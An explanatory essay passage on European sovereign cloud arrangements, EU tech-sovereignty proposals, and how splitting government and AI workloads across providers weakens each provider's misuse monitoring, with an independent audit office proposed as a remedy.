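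Sovereign clouds are meant to give a state more control without requiring it to build everything itself. The term covers different kinds of products. Some American providers run separate European clouds with European staff. In other cases, a local company runs an American provider's software. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud services this way. Other European companies sell clouds built mainly on their own or open-source software.

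These differences in ownership matter most when a foreign state gives an order. Under the CLOUD Act, an American parent company may have to produce data that its European subsidiary holds. A locally owned operator is better protected, but may lose software updates if the US government restricts them. Under either arrangement, a sovereign copy of Microsoft's email service could contain the same hidden defect as the original, although the conditions that trigger the defect might not occur in both on the same day.

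In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act and said it wanted to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. By July 2026 it had put forward a wider "tech sovereignty package" that would restrict the use of American clouds for sensitive government data, according to The Next Web. Commission proposals become law only after the European Parliament and the member states agree, which often takes more than a year. The member states are divided over how far to reduce their reliance on American companies.

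A restriction based on a provider's nationality would reduce the risk from orders by American authorities. It could make outages more likely at first if ministries moved to smaller companies with less spare capacity, and it could leave governments dependent on a few providers again if one or two European firms won most of the work. The effect on oversight would depend on the contract, because a French provider has no more reason than an American one to give its logs to an auditor unless the customer insists.

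### What each provider can still see

Spreading work across clouds reduces dependence, but it also means each provider sees less of what any one user does. Suppose a caseworker uses the summariser to look up neighbours' claims 20 times a month, and each provider's system flags any user who makes 15 suspicious requests a month. A single provider handling all the requests would flag the caseworker. If the ministry divided its requests equally between two providers, each would see about ten of the lookups and neither would flag the caseworker.

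The same happens when an AI developer splits a training run among several providers and stays below a reporting threshold on each. If a government encouraged its departments to use several clouds for resilience, splitting work among providers would become ordinary, and so less useful as a warning sign.

The ministry can solve the caseworker problem itself. Every request passes through its own application before reaching either cloud, so it can keep a single log and check it for misuse. But if the ministry itself misuses the system, it would hold the only complete record of what it did. With publicly owned machines, no outside company would have any record at all.

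An independent body, such as a national audit office, could collect and combine the providers' records. It could decide what to investigate from the chip-hours, the number of requests, the model versions and a list of every time someone read stored data, without needing the text of any claim. Even these limited records would show a spy or a hostile insider how the government's computing is laid out, so the audit office would have to protect them at least as well as the ministries protect their own systems.
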